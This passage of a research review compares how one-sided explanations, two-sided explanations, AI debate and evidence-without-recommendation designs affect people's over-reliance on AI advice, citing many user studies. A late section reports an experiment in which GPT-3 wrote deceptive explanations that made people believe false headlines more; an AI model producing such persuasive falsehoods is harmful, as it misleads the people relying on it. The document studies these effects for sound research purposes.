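Si and colleagues point out that the group shown two-sided explanations did not see ChatGPT's verdict. Compared with the group shown one-sided explanations, its members therefore gained an opposing argument and lost a recommendation. Either change could have reduced over-reliance, since people can't simply accept a recommendation they haven't seen. Giving evidence without a recommendation is a separate design from showing both sides.

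No group in this experiment saw the verdict together with both arguments, so the results can't separate the effect of adding the opposing argument from the effect of removing the verdict. If such a group resisted wrong verdicts as well as the group that saw both arguments without a verdict, the opposing argument would explain the improvement. If it did no better than the group with the one-sided explanation, removing the verdict would explain it.

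On claims ChatGPT got wrong, people who saw the passages with a verdict and a one-sided explanation were less accurate than people who saw the passages alone (43% vs 54%). On claims it got right, they were more accurate (87% vs 79%). With only 16 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that a verdict can sway people towards the AI's answer even when they can also see the evidence.

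### Keeping the recommendation

In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) kept the AI's recommendation and added a case against it. They used the same kind of hotel-review task as Schemmer and colleagues. All 178 participants saw the same 20 reviews and the same classifier's label for each. One group saw only the label, and another also saw highlighted words that supported it. A third group saw the label and those highlights, plus a second classifier's opposite label with highlighted words supporting that one. The last group saw one classifier's highlights for both answers, in two colours.

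People who saw the second classifier's case over-relied significantly less than people who saw the one-sided explanation (p < 0.001), and the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Reingold and colleagues argue that participants did not simply become more dismissive of the AI, since that would have lowered their accuracy.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the first classifier was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews. Suppose the second classifier made people 20 percentage points less likely to agree with the first one on every review. They would lose 2.4 correct answers on the 12 reviews it got right and gain 1.6 on the 8 it got wrong. Accuracy would fall by only 4 percentage points, which could easily go undetected with about 45 people per group. The first classifier is normally 87% accurate, and at that rate the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy by about 15 points.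 The experiment shows that people accepted wrong advice less often, but not whether they also rejected correct advice more often.

It also doesn't show that the reasons against the advice caused the difference. People who saw one classifier's evidence for both answers over-relied more than people who saw two classifiers disagree (p = 0.009). Both groups saw reasons against the recommendation, but only the second group learned that another model had given the opposite answer. That disagreement may have mattered more than the highlighted words. Some participants said they distrusted the AI's suggestions, and a few said they had followed whichever label came with more highlighting.

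If disagreement is what matters, a second opinion should reduce over-reliance even when it comes without reasons. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in three pre-registered experiments, reported in *Does More Advice Help?*. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, and saw the label given by an AI model that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's answer as a second opinion. These opinions came from people who had agreed with the AI often, about half the time, or seldom.

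Second opinions reduced over-reliance by between 0.26 and 0.44 standard deviations, with the largest effect when the people giving them seldom agreed with the AI. They also increased under-reliance by between 0.14 and 0.22 standard deviations. Accuracy did not change significantly. It rose more when the AI was wrong than it fell when the AI was right, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

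The researchers' statistical model also shows what happened when the second opinion contradicted the AI. For people whose second opinions came from someone who usually agreed with the AI, its coefficients imply the following rates for a typical participant and review:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | D-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 87% | 79% | 0.33 |
| Second opinion contradicts the AI | 67% | 55% | 0.32 |

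With only two possible answers, an opinion that contradicts the AI is right only when the AI is wrong. Participants gave wrong objections almost as much weight as right ones. Even a second opinion that agreed with wrong advice made people less likely to follow it than if they had seen no second opinion. In the used-car experiment, by contrast, showing two verdicts that agreed raised acceptance. Perhaps seeing another person's answers reminded participants that they could make up their own minds.

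In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinions came from another AI model. The stated source made no clear difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups with second opinions, and accuracy fell significantly in two of them. In the third experiment, people could choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once over-relied less than comparable people without that option, and did not under-rely more, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Because people chose whether to ask, this is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

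Adding other text beside a recommendation may have no effect. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used an AI model's help to predict individuals' incomes or whether individuals would reoffend. Adding a language model's analysis did not change their accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) studies explicit counter-explanations beside a recommendation, mainly to find out whether to show them only when a user's trust is high. It cites earlier studies in which people over-relied less when shown evidence for other answers than when shown ordinary supporting explanations.

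### Two arguments and a chance to ask

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two-sided arguments while keeping the AI's answer visible. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The researchers worried that people who know an AI is usually right would look for signs that it is right again.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and could revise their answers. Everyone could press a button to ask the model the question directly. Before the chat, half the participants read an argument for each option. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

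People who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer. The chat raised the odds they gave to this answer about threefold, compared with about fivefold for people who hadn't read the arguments. Final accuracy was 73% for those who read the arguments and 69% for the others, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved (p = 0.43). The model alone scored 75%, so people would have done at least as well by accepting its answer every time.

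In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that people who read the arguments were more accurate on questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), and did not find a matching loss on questions it got right. If that result is reliable, it matches design C in the invented example. However, they found no significant effect in a planned test of whether the arguments made people more selective in following the model (p = 0.48).

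The model's inconsistency makes the result harder to interpret. In 72 conversations, the participant answered correctly even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the correct answer during the chat, so the participant may have followed good advice rather than resisted bad advice. In another 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. They would have fewer chances to do either with a more consistent model.

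The second study shows why people may need someone else to supply the case against the AI, although it did not test two-sided arguments. It is the main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the shorter version published at the AAAI conference. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer.

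The lists did not help. People who had them scored 73%, and those without them scored 74%. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Some said they had concluded that the AI was right because they found nothing to contradict it. Experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Searching for a counterargument is also harder than reading one.

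### Debates with a human judge

Researchers have proposed AI debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that researchers assign to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The debates include no recommendation, so these experiments have the same confound as the one by Si and colleagues. But they test whether people can pick out the right answer after hearing a good case for each.

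In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. In each session, a judge gave an initial answer, then heard from one or two copies of GPT-4o for three rounds and could ask questions. The copies had access to scientific sources and cited them.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, but the table shows a large difference between sessions where the adviser was right and sessions where the adviser was wrong. The table's last row combines the rows above it.

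| Judge's first answer | After a right adviser | After a wrong adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 89.6% correct | 49.3% correct |
| Wrong | 74.7% correct | 18.9% correct |
| All sessions | 84% correct | 37% correct |

When judges started with the right answer, a wrong adviser talked them out of it in about half of the sessions. A right adviser corrected judges who started out wrong three quarters of the time. Debate protected judges from being talked out of right answers, but it helped them less than a right adviser did in correcting wrong ones. Debate's result of 70.1% lies between the results for right and wrong advisers.

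As in the army experiments, the effect of hearing both sides varied with people's prior opinions. Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser (p < 0.01). For sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

The newest such experiments used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. The model argued both sides, with three turns of at most 100 words for each. The researchers made each debater stick to one position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same answer. This removed the clue that had helped some of the fact-checkers.

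When people judged a debate alone, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of their improvement may not have come from the arguments. They still finished about 9 percentage points above people who heard one adviser, close to the 10-point gap found by Rahman and colleagues.

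Both experiments compared debate with an adviser who was wrong about half of the time. A real system gives the answer it rates most likely, and on many questions it is right much more than half of the time. Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with a method such as debate than with a leading model that argued for its own answer. Carro and colleagues' experiments do not make that comparison, because they also assigned the adviser a side to argue.

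### How the AI's accuracy decides

Whether two-sided explanations improve decisions depends on how often the AI is right. Let p be the share of advice that is right. Let L be the accuracy that people lose on these cases when they see both sides, and G the accuracy that they gain on cases where the advice is wrong. The overall change in accuracy is then:

$$\text{change} = (1 - p)\,G - p\,L$$

This is positive only if the AI's accuracy is below a break-even point:

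$$p < \frac{G}{G + L}$$

In the fact-checking experiment, two-sided explanations raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points on claims ChatGPT got wrong and lowered it by 14 points on claims it got right. These effects would cancel out if ChatGPT were right on 60% of claims, which is 21 / (21 + 14). It was right on 78%, so over 100 claims, people would gain about 5 correct answers where ChatGPT was wrong and lose about 11 where it was right.

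In the COVID-19 experiment, people's accuracy with debate was about 33 points higher than with a wrong adviser and about 14 points lower than with a right one. Debate and an adviser would therefore work equally well if the adviser were right 70% of the time. The next table applies the results of both experiments to AI systems of different accuracy. It assumes that people would treat each kind of advice as they did in the experiments, and that they would still answer 70.1% of questions correctly with debate.

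| AI's accuracy | Fact-checking, one-sided explanation | Fact-checking, two-sided explanation | COVID-19 claims, one adviser | COVID-19 claims, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.0% | 64.5% | 60.7% | 70.1% |
| 60% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| 70% | 71.4% | 67.9% | 70.0% | 70.1% |
| 80% | 76.6% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 70.1% |
| 90% | 81.8% | 71.3% | 79.3% | 70.1% |

The break-even points are uncertain. With 16 people per group, the gain in the fact-checking experiment could plausibly be between 5 and 37 points, and the loss between 4 and 24. People would probably also trust a better AI more, which would raise their accuracy when it was right and lower it when it was wrong. Both experiments removed the recommendation when they added an argument, so neither shows the break-even point for adding a counterargument while keeping the recommendation on the screen.

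The film reviews offer a rough comparison for that design. When a second opinion from someone who usually agreed with the AI contradicted it, people's acceptance of wrong advice fell by 24 percentage points and their acceptance of right advice fell by 20. At those rates, the second opinion improves decisions overall only if the AI is right in fewer than about 55% of the cases where it is contradicted. Its accuracy in those cases may differ from its overall accuracy.

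Recchia and colleagues' first study suggests a more favourable answer. If two-sided arguments do no harm when the AI is right, L is zero and they improve decisions however accurate the AI is. But each group answered only 288 questions that the AI got right, so the study could easily have missed a loss of 5 percentage points. If the gain on wrong advice were 20 points, a loss of that size would put the break-even point at 80% AI accuracy. A larger experiment that showed both groups the AI's recommendation and reported results for right and wrong advice separately could settle whether such a loss exists.

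Someone may also reasonably accept lower accuracy to avoid being misled, for the ethical reason that Schemmer and colleagues give. At ChatGPT's 78% accuracy in the fact-checking experiment, two-sided explanations would be worth using if each mistake from following wrong advice were at least 2.4 times as bad as one from rejecting right advice.

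## What happens when the AI gives evidence for each option but no recommendation?

The fact-checkers in Si and colleagues' study read two opposing arguments without a verdict, so it is unclear whether the second argument or the missing verdict made them more cautious. Some researchers leave out the verdict on purpose. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that the user suggest an answer and the system supply evidence for and against it, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

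### Starting from the user's own hypothesis

Miller compares two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster gives an opinion on every decision, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are planning to do, points out evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you mention, but never gives an answer. When Miller described them at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. He thinks current explainable AI resembles Bluster, since even contrastive explanations support only the AI's choice.

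In his main example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system highlights the three that are reasonably likely, without choosing between them. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can examine melanoma in the same way before she decides.

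Miller argues that giving evidence for each option suits the way people make decisions. When people notice something unexpected, they think of possible causes, look for evidence for and against each one, and settle on the one that fits best. Philosophers call this abductive reasoning. Klein and colleagues similarly found that experts used intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few, then examined these one at a time. An ordinary explanation interrupts this process, because the doctor has to work out why the system predicted melanoma when she wants to know what caused the lesion.

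A recommendation may also fix a doctor's attention on one answer too early. Miller cites a study by Rudolph in which trainee anaesthetists who fixed on their first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better. The best performers formed a hypothesis quickly and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show people contrary evidence, but it doesn't establish that they are better off without a recommendation. A doctor could treat the AI's diagnosis as her first hypothesis and test it, provided the system also supplied the evidence against it.

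If an AI is right nine times out of ten and its users are right seven times out of ten, hiding its recommendation throws away useful information. Working through the evidence for several options should also take longer than reading one recommendation. Miller partly accepts these objections. He recommends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people face rarely and have time to explore, and allows that recommendations may work better when an organisation makes decisions at scale. He expects evaluative AI to demand more mental effort. He also admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, but hopes that choosing which options to examine will hold their attention.

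### How much a finding counts

A system that supplies evidence needs a way to measure how strongly each finding supports a hypothesis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence. It is the logarithm of how much likelier the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \ln \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{hypothesis true})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{hypothesis false})}$$

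A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero makes no difference. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 25% chance that a patient has a disease. Fever occurs in 60% of people with the disease and 20% of comparable people without it, so the weight for fever is ln(0.6 / 0.2) = +1.10. A rash occurs in 20% of people with the disease and 30% of those without it, so the weight for a rash is ln(0.2 / 0.3) = −0.41.

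If the patient has both fever and a rash, the weights add up to 0.69. Undoing the logarithm gives 2, which means the findings double the odds. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3, and doubling them gives 2 to 3, or 40%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Among 1,000 patients with the same 25% starting chance, 250 have the disease, and 30 of them have both findings. Of the 750 without the disease, 45 have both. So 30 of the 75 patients with both findings, or 40%, have the disease.

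The total weight in this example is positive, but the patient probably doesn't have the disease. The weights measure only how far the findings should change the doctor's mind, so she has to combine them with how common the disease is. A doctor who reads a positive total as "probably true" will diagnose rare diseases too often.

Adding the weights is correct only if the findings are independent, both among people who have the disease and among people who don't. Within each group, people with a fever must be as likely to have a rash as people without a fever. Suppose the second finding were sweating instead of a rash, and everyone with a fever sweated and nobody else did. Sweating would then also have a weight of 1.10, and the total of 2.20 would multiply the odds by nine, raising the chance of disease from 25% to 75%. But sweating adds nothing to what the doctor learned from the fever, so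 the correct figure is 50%.

Independence is harder to achieve with more than two options. If the hypothesis is that a house is mid-priced, it is false for both cheap and expensive houses. Expensive houses tend to have better construction and better kitchens than cheap ones, so these features are correlated among houses that aren't mid-priced, even if they are independent within each price band. Le and colleagues used a model that assumes independence within each band.

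If all the options are equally likely beforehand, the model in their study can recommend the one with the highest total weight. When the system shows the weights but hides the recommendation, the user has to do the addition herself. This is worthwhile mainly if she notices that two options are close or has information the model lacks, for example that two findings overlap or that one is irrelevant. Le and colleagues describe a doctor who ignores evidence based on dense hair around a skin lesion, which amounts to setting its weight to zero.

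### Pricing houses with and without a recommendation

Le and colleagues tested evaluative AI with 302 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether 12 American houses had a low, medium or high price, and saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the model's prediction and the weight each fact gave it. A second group saw the same weights without the prediction, so they didn't know which price the evidence supported. The third group saw weights for all three prices but no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model's prediction was wrong for half of them.

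Participants divided 100 points between the three prices according to how likely they thought each one was. The researchers measured decision quality with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the likelihood people gave their answer and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most. The rates of over-reliance and under-reliance in the table compare people's answers with the model's prediction, whether or not people saw that prediction. D-prime is calculated from the averages.

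| | Prediction with evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 102 | 99 | 101 |
| Time taken (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| D-prime | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

Earlier experiments hid the prediction and showed evidence for every option at the same time, and these results help to separate the effects of the two changes. Over-reliance was about 20 percentage points lower without the prediction, whether people saw evidence for one price or for all three. Showing evidence for all three prices, rather than only for the hidden prediction, mainly helped when the model was right, raising agreement with it from 59% to 76%. People who saw evidence for every price were also better at telling right predictions from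 wrong ones than people who saw the recommendation. The two-sided explanations in the fact-checking experiment did not produce this improvement.

The improvement in decision quality was small but statistically significant (p = 0.016 compared with showing the recommendation, and p = 0.003 compared with showing evidence for the hidden prediction). Rating every chosen answer 50% likely would have given a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than any group's average. No group saw both the prediction and evidence for all three prices, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the prediction is necessary once people have the rest of the evidence.

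These results don't support the objection about time, since the three groups took almost equally long. But there were only three prices and six facts, and comparing more options would presumably take longer.

The objection about accuracy is harder to answer. Compared with showing the recommendation, showing evidence for all three prices lowered agreement with right predictions by 6.6 points and with wrong ones by 20.6. If everyone who avoided a wrong prediction had chosen the correct price instead, the two designs would lead to equally accurate decisions with a model that was right 76% of the time. Some of those people must have chosen the other wrong price, so the break-even point is lower. If half of them chose correctly, it would be 61%. With a model that was right 90% of the time, hiding the recommendation would lead to at least 4 fewer correct answers per 100, assuming people behaved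 as they did here.

In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices. Those who saw evidence for all three prices mentioned it more often than the other groups, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. Those who saw evidence for a hidden prediction mostly ignored it and judged from the facts about the house, probably because they couldn't tell what the evidence was for.

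Evidence can also mislead people as effectively as a recommendation. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant who saw this evidence chose medium, but the price was high. Hiding the recommendation can't protect people in such a case, because they can infer it from the weights of the evidence.

### Evidence from a photograph

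*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes EvaSKan, a tool to help diagnose skin lesions. It has to extract its evidence from an image, whereas a tool for house prices can use facts already recorded about each house. The user uploads a magnified photograph and selects one of seven diagnoses. EvaSKan then marks features of the lesion and gives each one a weight for or against that diagnosis.

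In one version, the features have names that a dermatologist would recognise, such as "regular pigmentation", which the model learned from labelled images. A doctor can check these against the photograph. In the other version, the software finds visual patterns by itself and numbers them from 1 to 8. The user sees five other photographs with the same pattern and has to work out what they have in common before checking for it in the original.

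Presenting evidence this way barely affected accuracy. On 140 test photographs, the strongest ordinary classifier had an F1-score of 80.3 out of 100, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The version with eight numbered patterns scored 80.6, and the version with named features scored 79.5. At this level of accuracy, the evidence will sometimes favour the wrong diagnosis, as it did for the mispriced house. The researchers trained the models on equal numbers of photographs for each diagnosis, so a doctor would have to allow for how rare some of these conditions are. They have not yet tested EvaSKan with doctors.

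### Criticising the user's reasoning

Evaluative AI responds to the answer a user is considering, without knowing why she favours it. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, also ask for her reasons and look for weaknesses in them.

Suppose a user thinks a house is mid-priced because of its age and living area. The model estimates the probability of a medium price from those two facts alone, averaging over possible values of the others. It then adds each fact she left out and removes each one she used, to see how the probability changes. The software raises three kinds of problem:

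- Her argument is incomplete if adding a fact, such as kitchen quality, would change the probability by more than 4 percentage points in either direction.
- It is unreliable if removing one of her facts would raise the probability by more than 4 points.
- It faces a conflict if other facts make a good case for a different price.

For each problem, the software first asks the user how the change would affect her confidence. It then gives the model's estimate, followed by a figure from past sales for comparison. She can revise her answer after each kind of problem, but she never sees the model's prediction.

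Tian and colleagues compared this with three other conditions in an experiment with 402 people. One group had no AI, another saw recommendations with explanations, and a third saw evidence for and against every price without a recommendation. The groups with AI priced each of ten houses before seeing the AI's help and again afterward. The model was right about 80% of the houses.

People were more accurate with either recommendations or evidence for every price than when working alone. Criticism of people's reasoning did not significantly improve their accuracy. Compared with recommendations, it reduced over-reliance from 67.0% to 54.3% (p = 0.035) but raised under-reliance from 20.2% to 28.1% (p = 0.019). The d-prime calculated from these rates, which measures how well people distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones, was 0.39 with recommendations and 0.47 with criticism,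 so most of the change was a general lean towards rejecting the model's answer. Over ten houses, an average user given criticism instead of recommendations would lose about 0.6 correct answers where the model was right and gain at most 0.25 where it was wrong.

When people saw evidence for every price and their first answer differed from the model's, they switched to the model's answer 39% of the time, even though they couldn't see that answer. The rate was similar with recommendations (41%) and lower with criticism (24%). This switching is helpful if the model is usually right, because its information still reaches the user. But it also suggests that people often treat the evidence as a recommendation.

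Participants rated the criticism as more mentally demanding than recommendations (3.9 versus 3.3 out of 5), and some complained that it gave too much information or made them doubt themselves. Of the 102 people who gave a usable answer, 75 said they would have preferred a direct recommendation and 22 preferred the criticism. Miller's audience had shown almost the reverse preference, but they were imagining a wise friend's help with a difficult decision, whereas these participants had just been paid a few dollars to spend about 25 minutes pricing houses.

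### Which users can weigh the evidence?

The house-price experiments show that people without special training can use evidence for each option when there are three options and a few familiar facts. Expertise seems to matter more with medical evidence, which is less familiar.

In *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), 16 spine surgeons and radiologists looked for fractures in 18 difficult X-rays. They diagnosed each X-ray alone and then saw two heat maps, one highlighting areas that supported a fracture and the other areas that supported no fracture. They then decided between the two, as a judge would. Both maps are meant to persuade, so one of them always supports the wrong diagnosis.

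With the maps, experienced clinicians became more accurate on the complex cases (p = 0.045). Less experienced clinicians benefited less, and Cabitza and colleagues suggest that weighing two opposed explanations may have overloaded them. However, everyone saw the maps on a second look at the same X-ray, and a second look alone might help experienced clinicians. The study also didn't compare the maps with a recommendation.

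De Vries, Franke and Schrills made that comparison in *Can Less Be More?*, using cases of broken forearms in children. They had 11 physicians and 10 medical students use two systems, one that recommended a diagnosis and treatment and another that let users test several possibilities. Four medical experts from a local hospital, rather than a real AI model, wrote the output of both systems, and some of it was deliberately wrong. The researchers report that removing the recommendation seemed to hurt students more than physicians in the cases with mistakes, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). A note under the results table also contradicts the method section about which system the figures favour. The study is too small to settle whether students need a recommendation.

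Criticism of people's reasoning also seems to work better for those who know the subject. Tian and colleagues found that it led to less over-reliance than recommendations did among people who said they knew the property market at least somewhat, but not among those who knew it less well. It also helped people with a university degree and people who described themselves as very familiar with AI. This last group did worse than others alone and with recommendations, so they had more room to improve. The researchers divided participants in five ways, which makes it more likely that some of these differences arose by chance.

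People with little knowledge of the subject probably need a verdict, at least when the AI is more reliable than they are. They can't easily tell which findings matter or notice that two of them overlap, so the evidence gives them more to read but no better way to check it. Experts who have no time to examine several options probably need a verdict too, under the same condition. Tian and colleagues likewise advise giving direct recommendations or lighter forms of help when decisions are urgent or unimportant and the AI is very reliable. They think criticism is more useful when the stakes are high or the AI is less accurate.

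A planned experiment could show how much accuracy experts and students each lose without a recommendation. *How to Explain in XAI?* (Fregosi, 2025) describes a study in which at least 50 clinicians and medical students will diagnose ten cases adapted from a medical journal. For five cases, they will see a single recommendation with an explanation, and the recommendation will be right 80% of the time. For the other five, they will see two competing diagnoses, each with a justification. Fregosi expects the single recommendation to produce more accurate diagnoses, even though her research group developed the opposed explanations.

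## Do two-sided explanations help or hurt understanding?

In the house-price experiment, people who saw evidence for every price were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones than people who saw a recommendation. Nobody tested whether the people who saw the evidence knew more about house prices afterwards, and a person can use evidence well on one question without learning anything that would help with the next.

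Two-sided explanations may teach more than one-sided ones, partly because they require more thought. To choose between two arguments, a reader has to understand both and compare them with what she already knows. The opposing argument can also show her where the case for the advice is weak. Suppose an AI says a used car is overpriced because its timing belt needs replacing. If the opposing argument is that the seller may already have replaced the belt, she learns that the AI's case depends on one fact she can check.

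Two-sided explanations may only confuse a novice who can't weigh one argument against the other. They can also create false balance, making a question look evenly divided when most of the evidence favours one answer. For example, if nine out of ten trials found that a drug works, giving equal space to the arguments for and against it suggests that the trials were evenly split. Language models make this more likely because they can write a fluent paragraph for either side. The reader might pick the right answer and still misunderstand the evidence.

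### Learning with and without a recommendation

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested what people learn from an AI's explanations while using them to make decisions. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat, and each fact came up in three questions spread through the quiz. The first question tested what participants already knew, the second came with help, and the third tested what they had learned.

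The researchers tested three kinds of AI help, each in a separate experiment. For comparison, each experiment also included facts for which participants got no AI help and learned only whether their answer was right. The table gives the average improvement over the first question, as a share of the largest possible improvement. Someone who went from 50% to 75% correct would score 0.5.

| Experiment | AI help | With AI help | Afterwards | Afterwards, for facts without AI help |
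|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (251 people) | Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 2 (268 people) | Recommendation and explanation, after the participant's own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 3 (221 people) | Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices at the time, but only explanations without a recommendation produced measurable learning (p = 0.0007). A repeat of the third experiment with about 300 other people supported this result. Gajos and Mamykina think people who saw a recommendation could follow it without using the explanation, whereas people who saw only an explanation, such as "avocados are a significant source of fat", had to work out which meal to choose.

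In the second experiment, answering first produced no measurable learning, although it had reduced over-reliance in earlier work. Less over-reliance is therefore not necessarily a sign of more learning. The researchers suggest that answering first may make people think harder about what they already know without making them combine that knowledge with the AI's information.

These explanations each stated one true fact that pointed to one meal, so they were not two-sided. The AI was always right, so the experiments couldn't measure over-reliance. Comparisons between the three designs are indirect because no experiment included more than one of them. The third experiment may also have drawn more attention to the explanation, because its on-screen arrows pointed there, while those in the other experiments pointed to the recommended answer.

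Still, the results suggest that if a two-sided explanation without a verdict teaches people more, the reason may be the missing verdict rather than the second side. The fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues left the same doubt about over-reliance. People may ignore both arguments, just as they might ignore a single one, if the verdict stays on the screen.

People high in need for cognition learned more from explanations without a recommendation than people low in it (0.39 against 0.26, p = 0.02). The two groups did not differ measurably when they got feedback instead of AI help. This fits the worry that people who don't enjoy effortful thinking benefit less from being left to work out the answer. Two opposing arguments would presumably take more effort to think through than one short fact.

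### When the false argument is just as convincing

A convincing argument for the wrong answer misled some of the fact-checkers in Si and colleagues' study. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how convincing a false argument can be. In their pre-registered experiment, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also read an explanation.

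GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations by completing the words "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", so the researchers had an honest explanation and a deceptive one for each headline. The experiment tested the two separately rather than showing them together as a two-sided explanation.

A wrong verdict without an explanation made people believe false headlines more and true headlines less. Adding a deceptive explanation strengthened both effects, by 0.32 points for false headlines (p = 0.009) and 0.72 points for true ones (p = 0.0001) in the paper's regression.

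Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not pre-registered this comparison, which counts the size of a change in either direction. People who already lean towards the truth have more room to move away from it. Someone who rates a true headline 4, for example, can go up by only one point but down by three. The result therefore doesn't show that a deceptive argument would persuade people more than an honest one if they read both. It does suggest that a false argument won't necessarily look weak to readers, even if it comes from a model far behind those of 2026. The researchers had picked the most relevant of several attempts, as someone trying to mislead people might.

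Readers did notice when a deceptive explanation was logically invalid, meaning that its claims would not have established the verdict even if they had been true. They believed false headlines less after reading invalid deceptive explanations than after reading valid ones (a difference of 0.35 points, p = 0.02). But when an argument is valid and its premise is false, checking the logic doesn't reveal the problem, and the reader has to know or find out that the premise is false.

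People who rated their own knowledge of a headline's topic higher believed false headlines more after reading a deceptive explanation (p = 0.02). The researchers didn't test participants' actual knowledge of the topics or what they understood after reading the explanations.

An accurate explanation can still mislead, because readers fill in what it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of accurate explanation of simple models and asked them to judge statements about what each explanation covered and what it did not. For example, a list of the smallest changes that would reverse a decision doesn't show which features matter most to the model, although a reader may think it does.

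Participants best understood charts of how much each feature mattered and pictures of the boundary between the model's decisions. They were also more likely to draw conclusions that the explanation didn't support from these two kinds of explanation than from the other kinds. Those who did so were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation didn't settle the question.

False balance could arise in the same way. When two opposing paragraphs are equally long and equally confident in tone, a reader may infer, without being told, that the evidence is evenly divided. The easier the paragraphs are to read, the less she may question that inference.

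### Feeling informed

People's ratings of their own understanding are unlikely to reveal such a mistake. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared these ratings with behaviour and a simple test. In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the recommendation. Another could also explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, such as which features mattered most and what would change the prediction. Three more groups got the same kinds of explanation through a chat. In the first chat, users chose questions from a fixed list. The second, based on Miller's evaluative AI, also compared the AI's reasoning with the three features the user had named as most important. In the third, GPT-4 answered users' typed questions. In the table, RAIR measures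 acceptance of right advice and RSR measures resistance to wrong advice.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Evaluative chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
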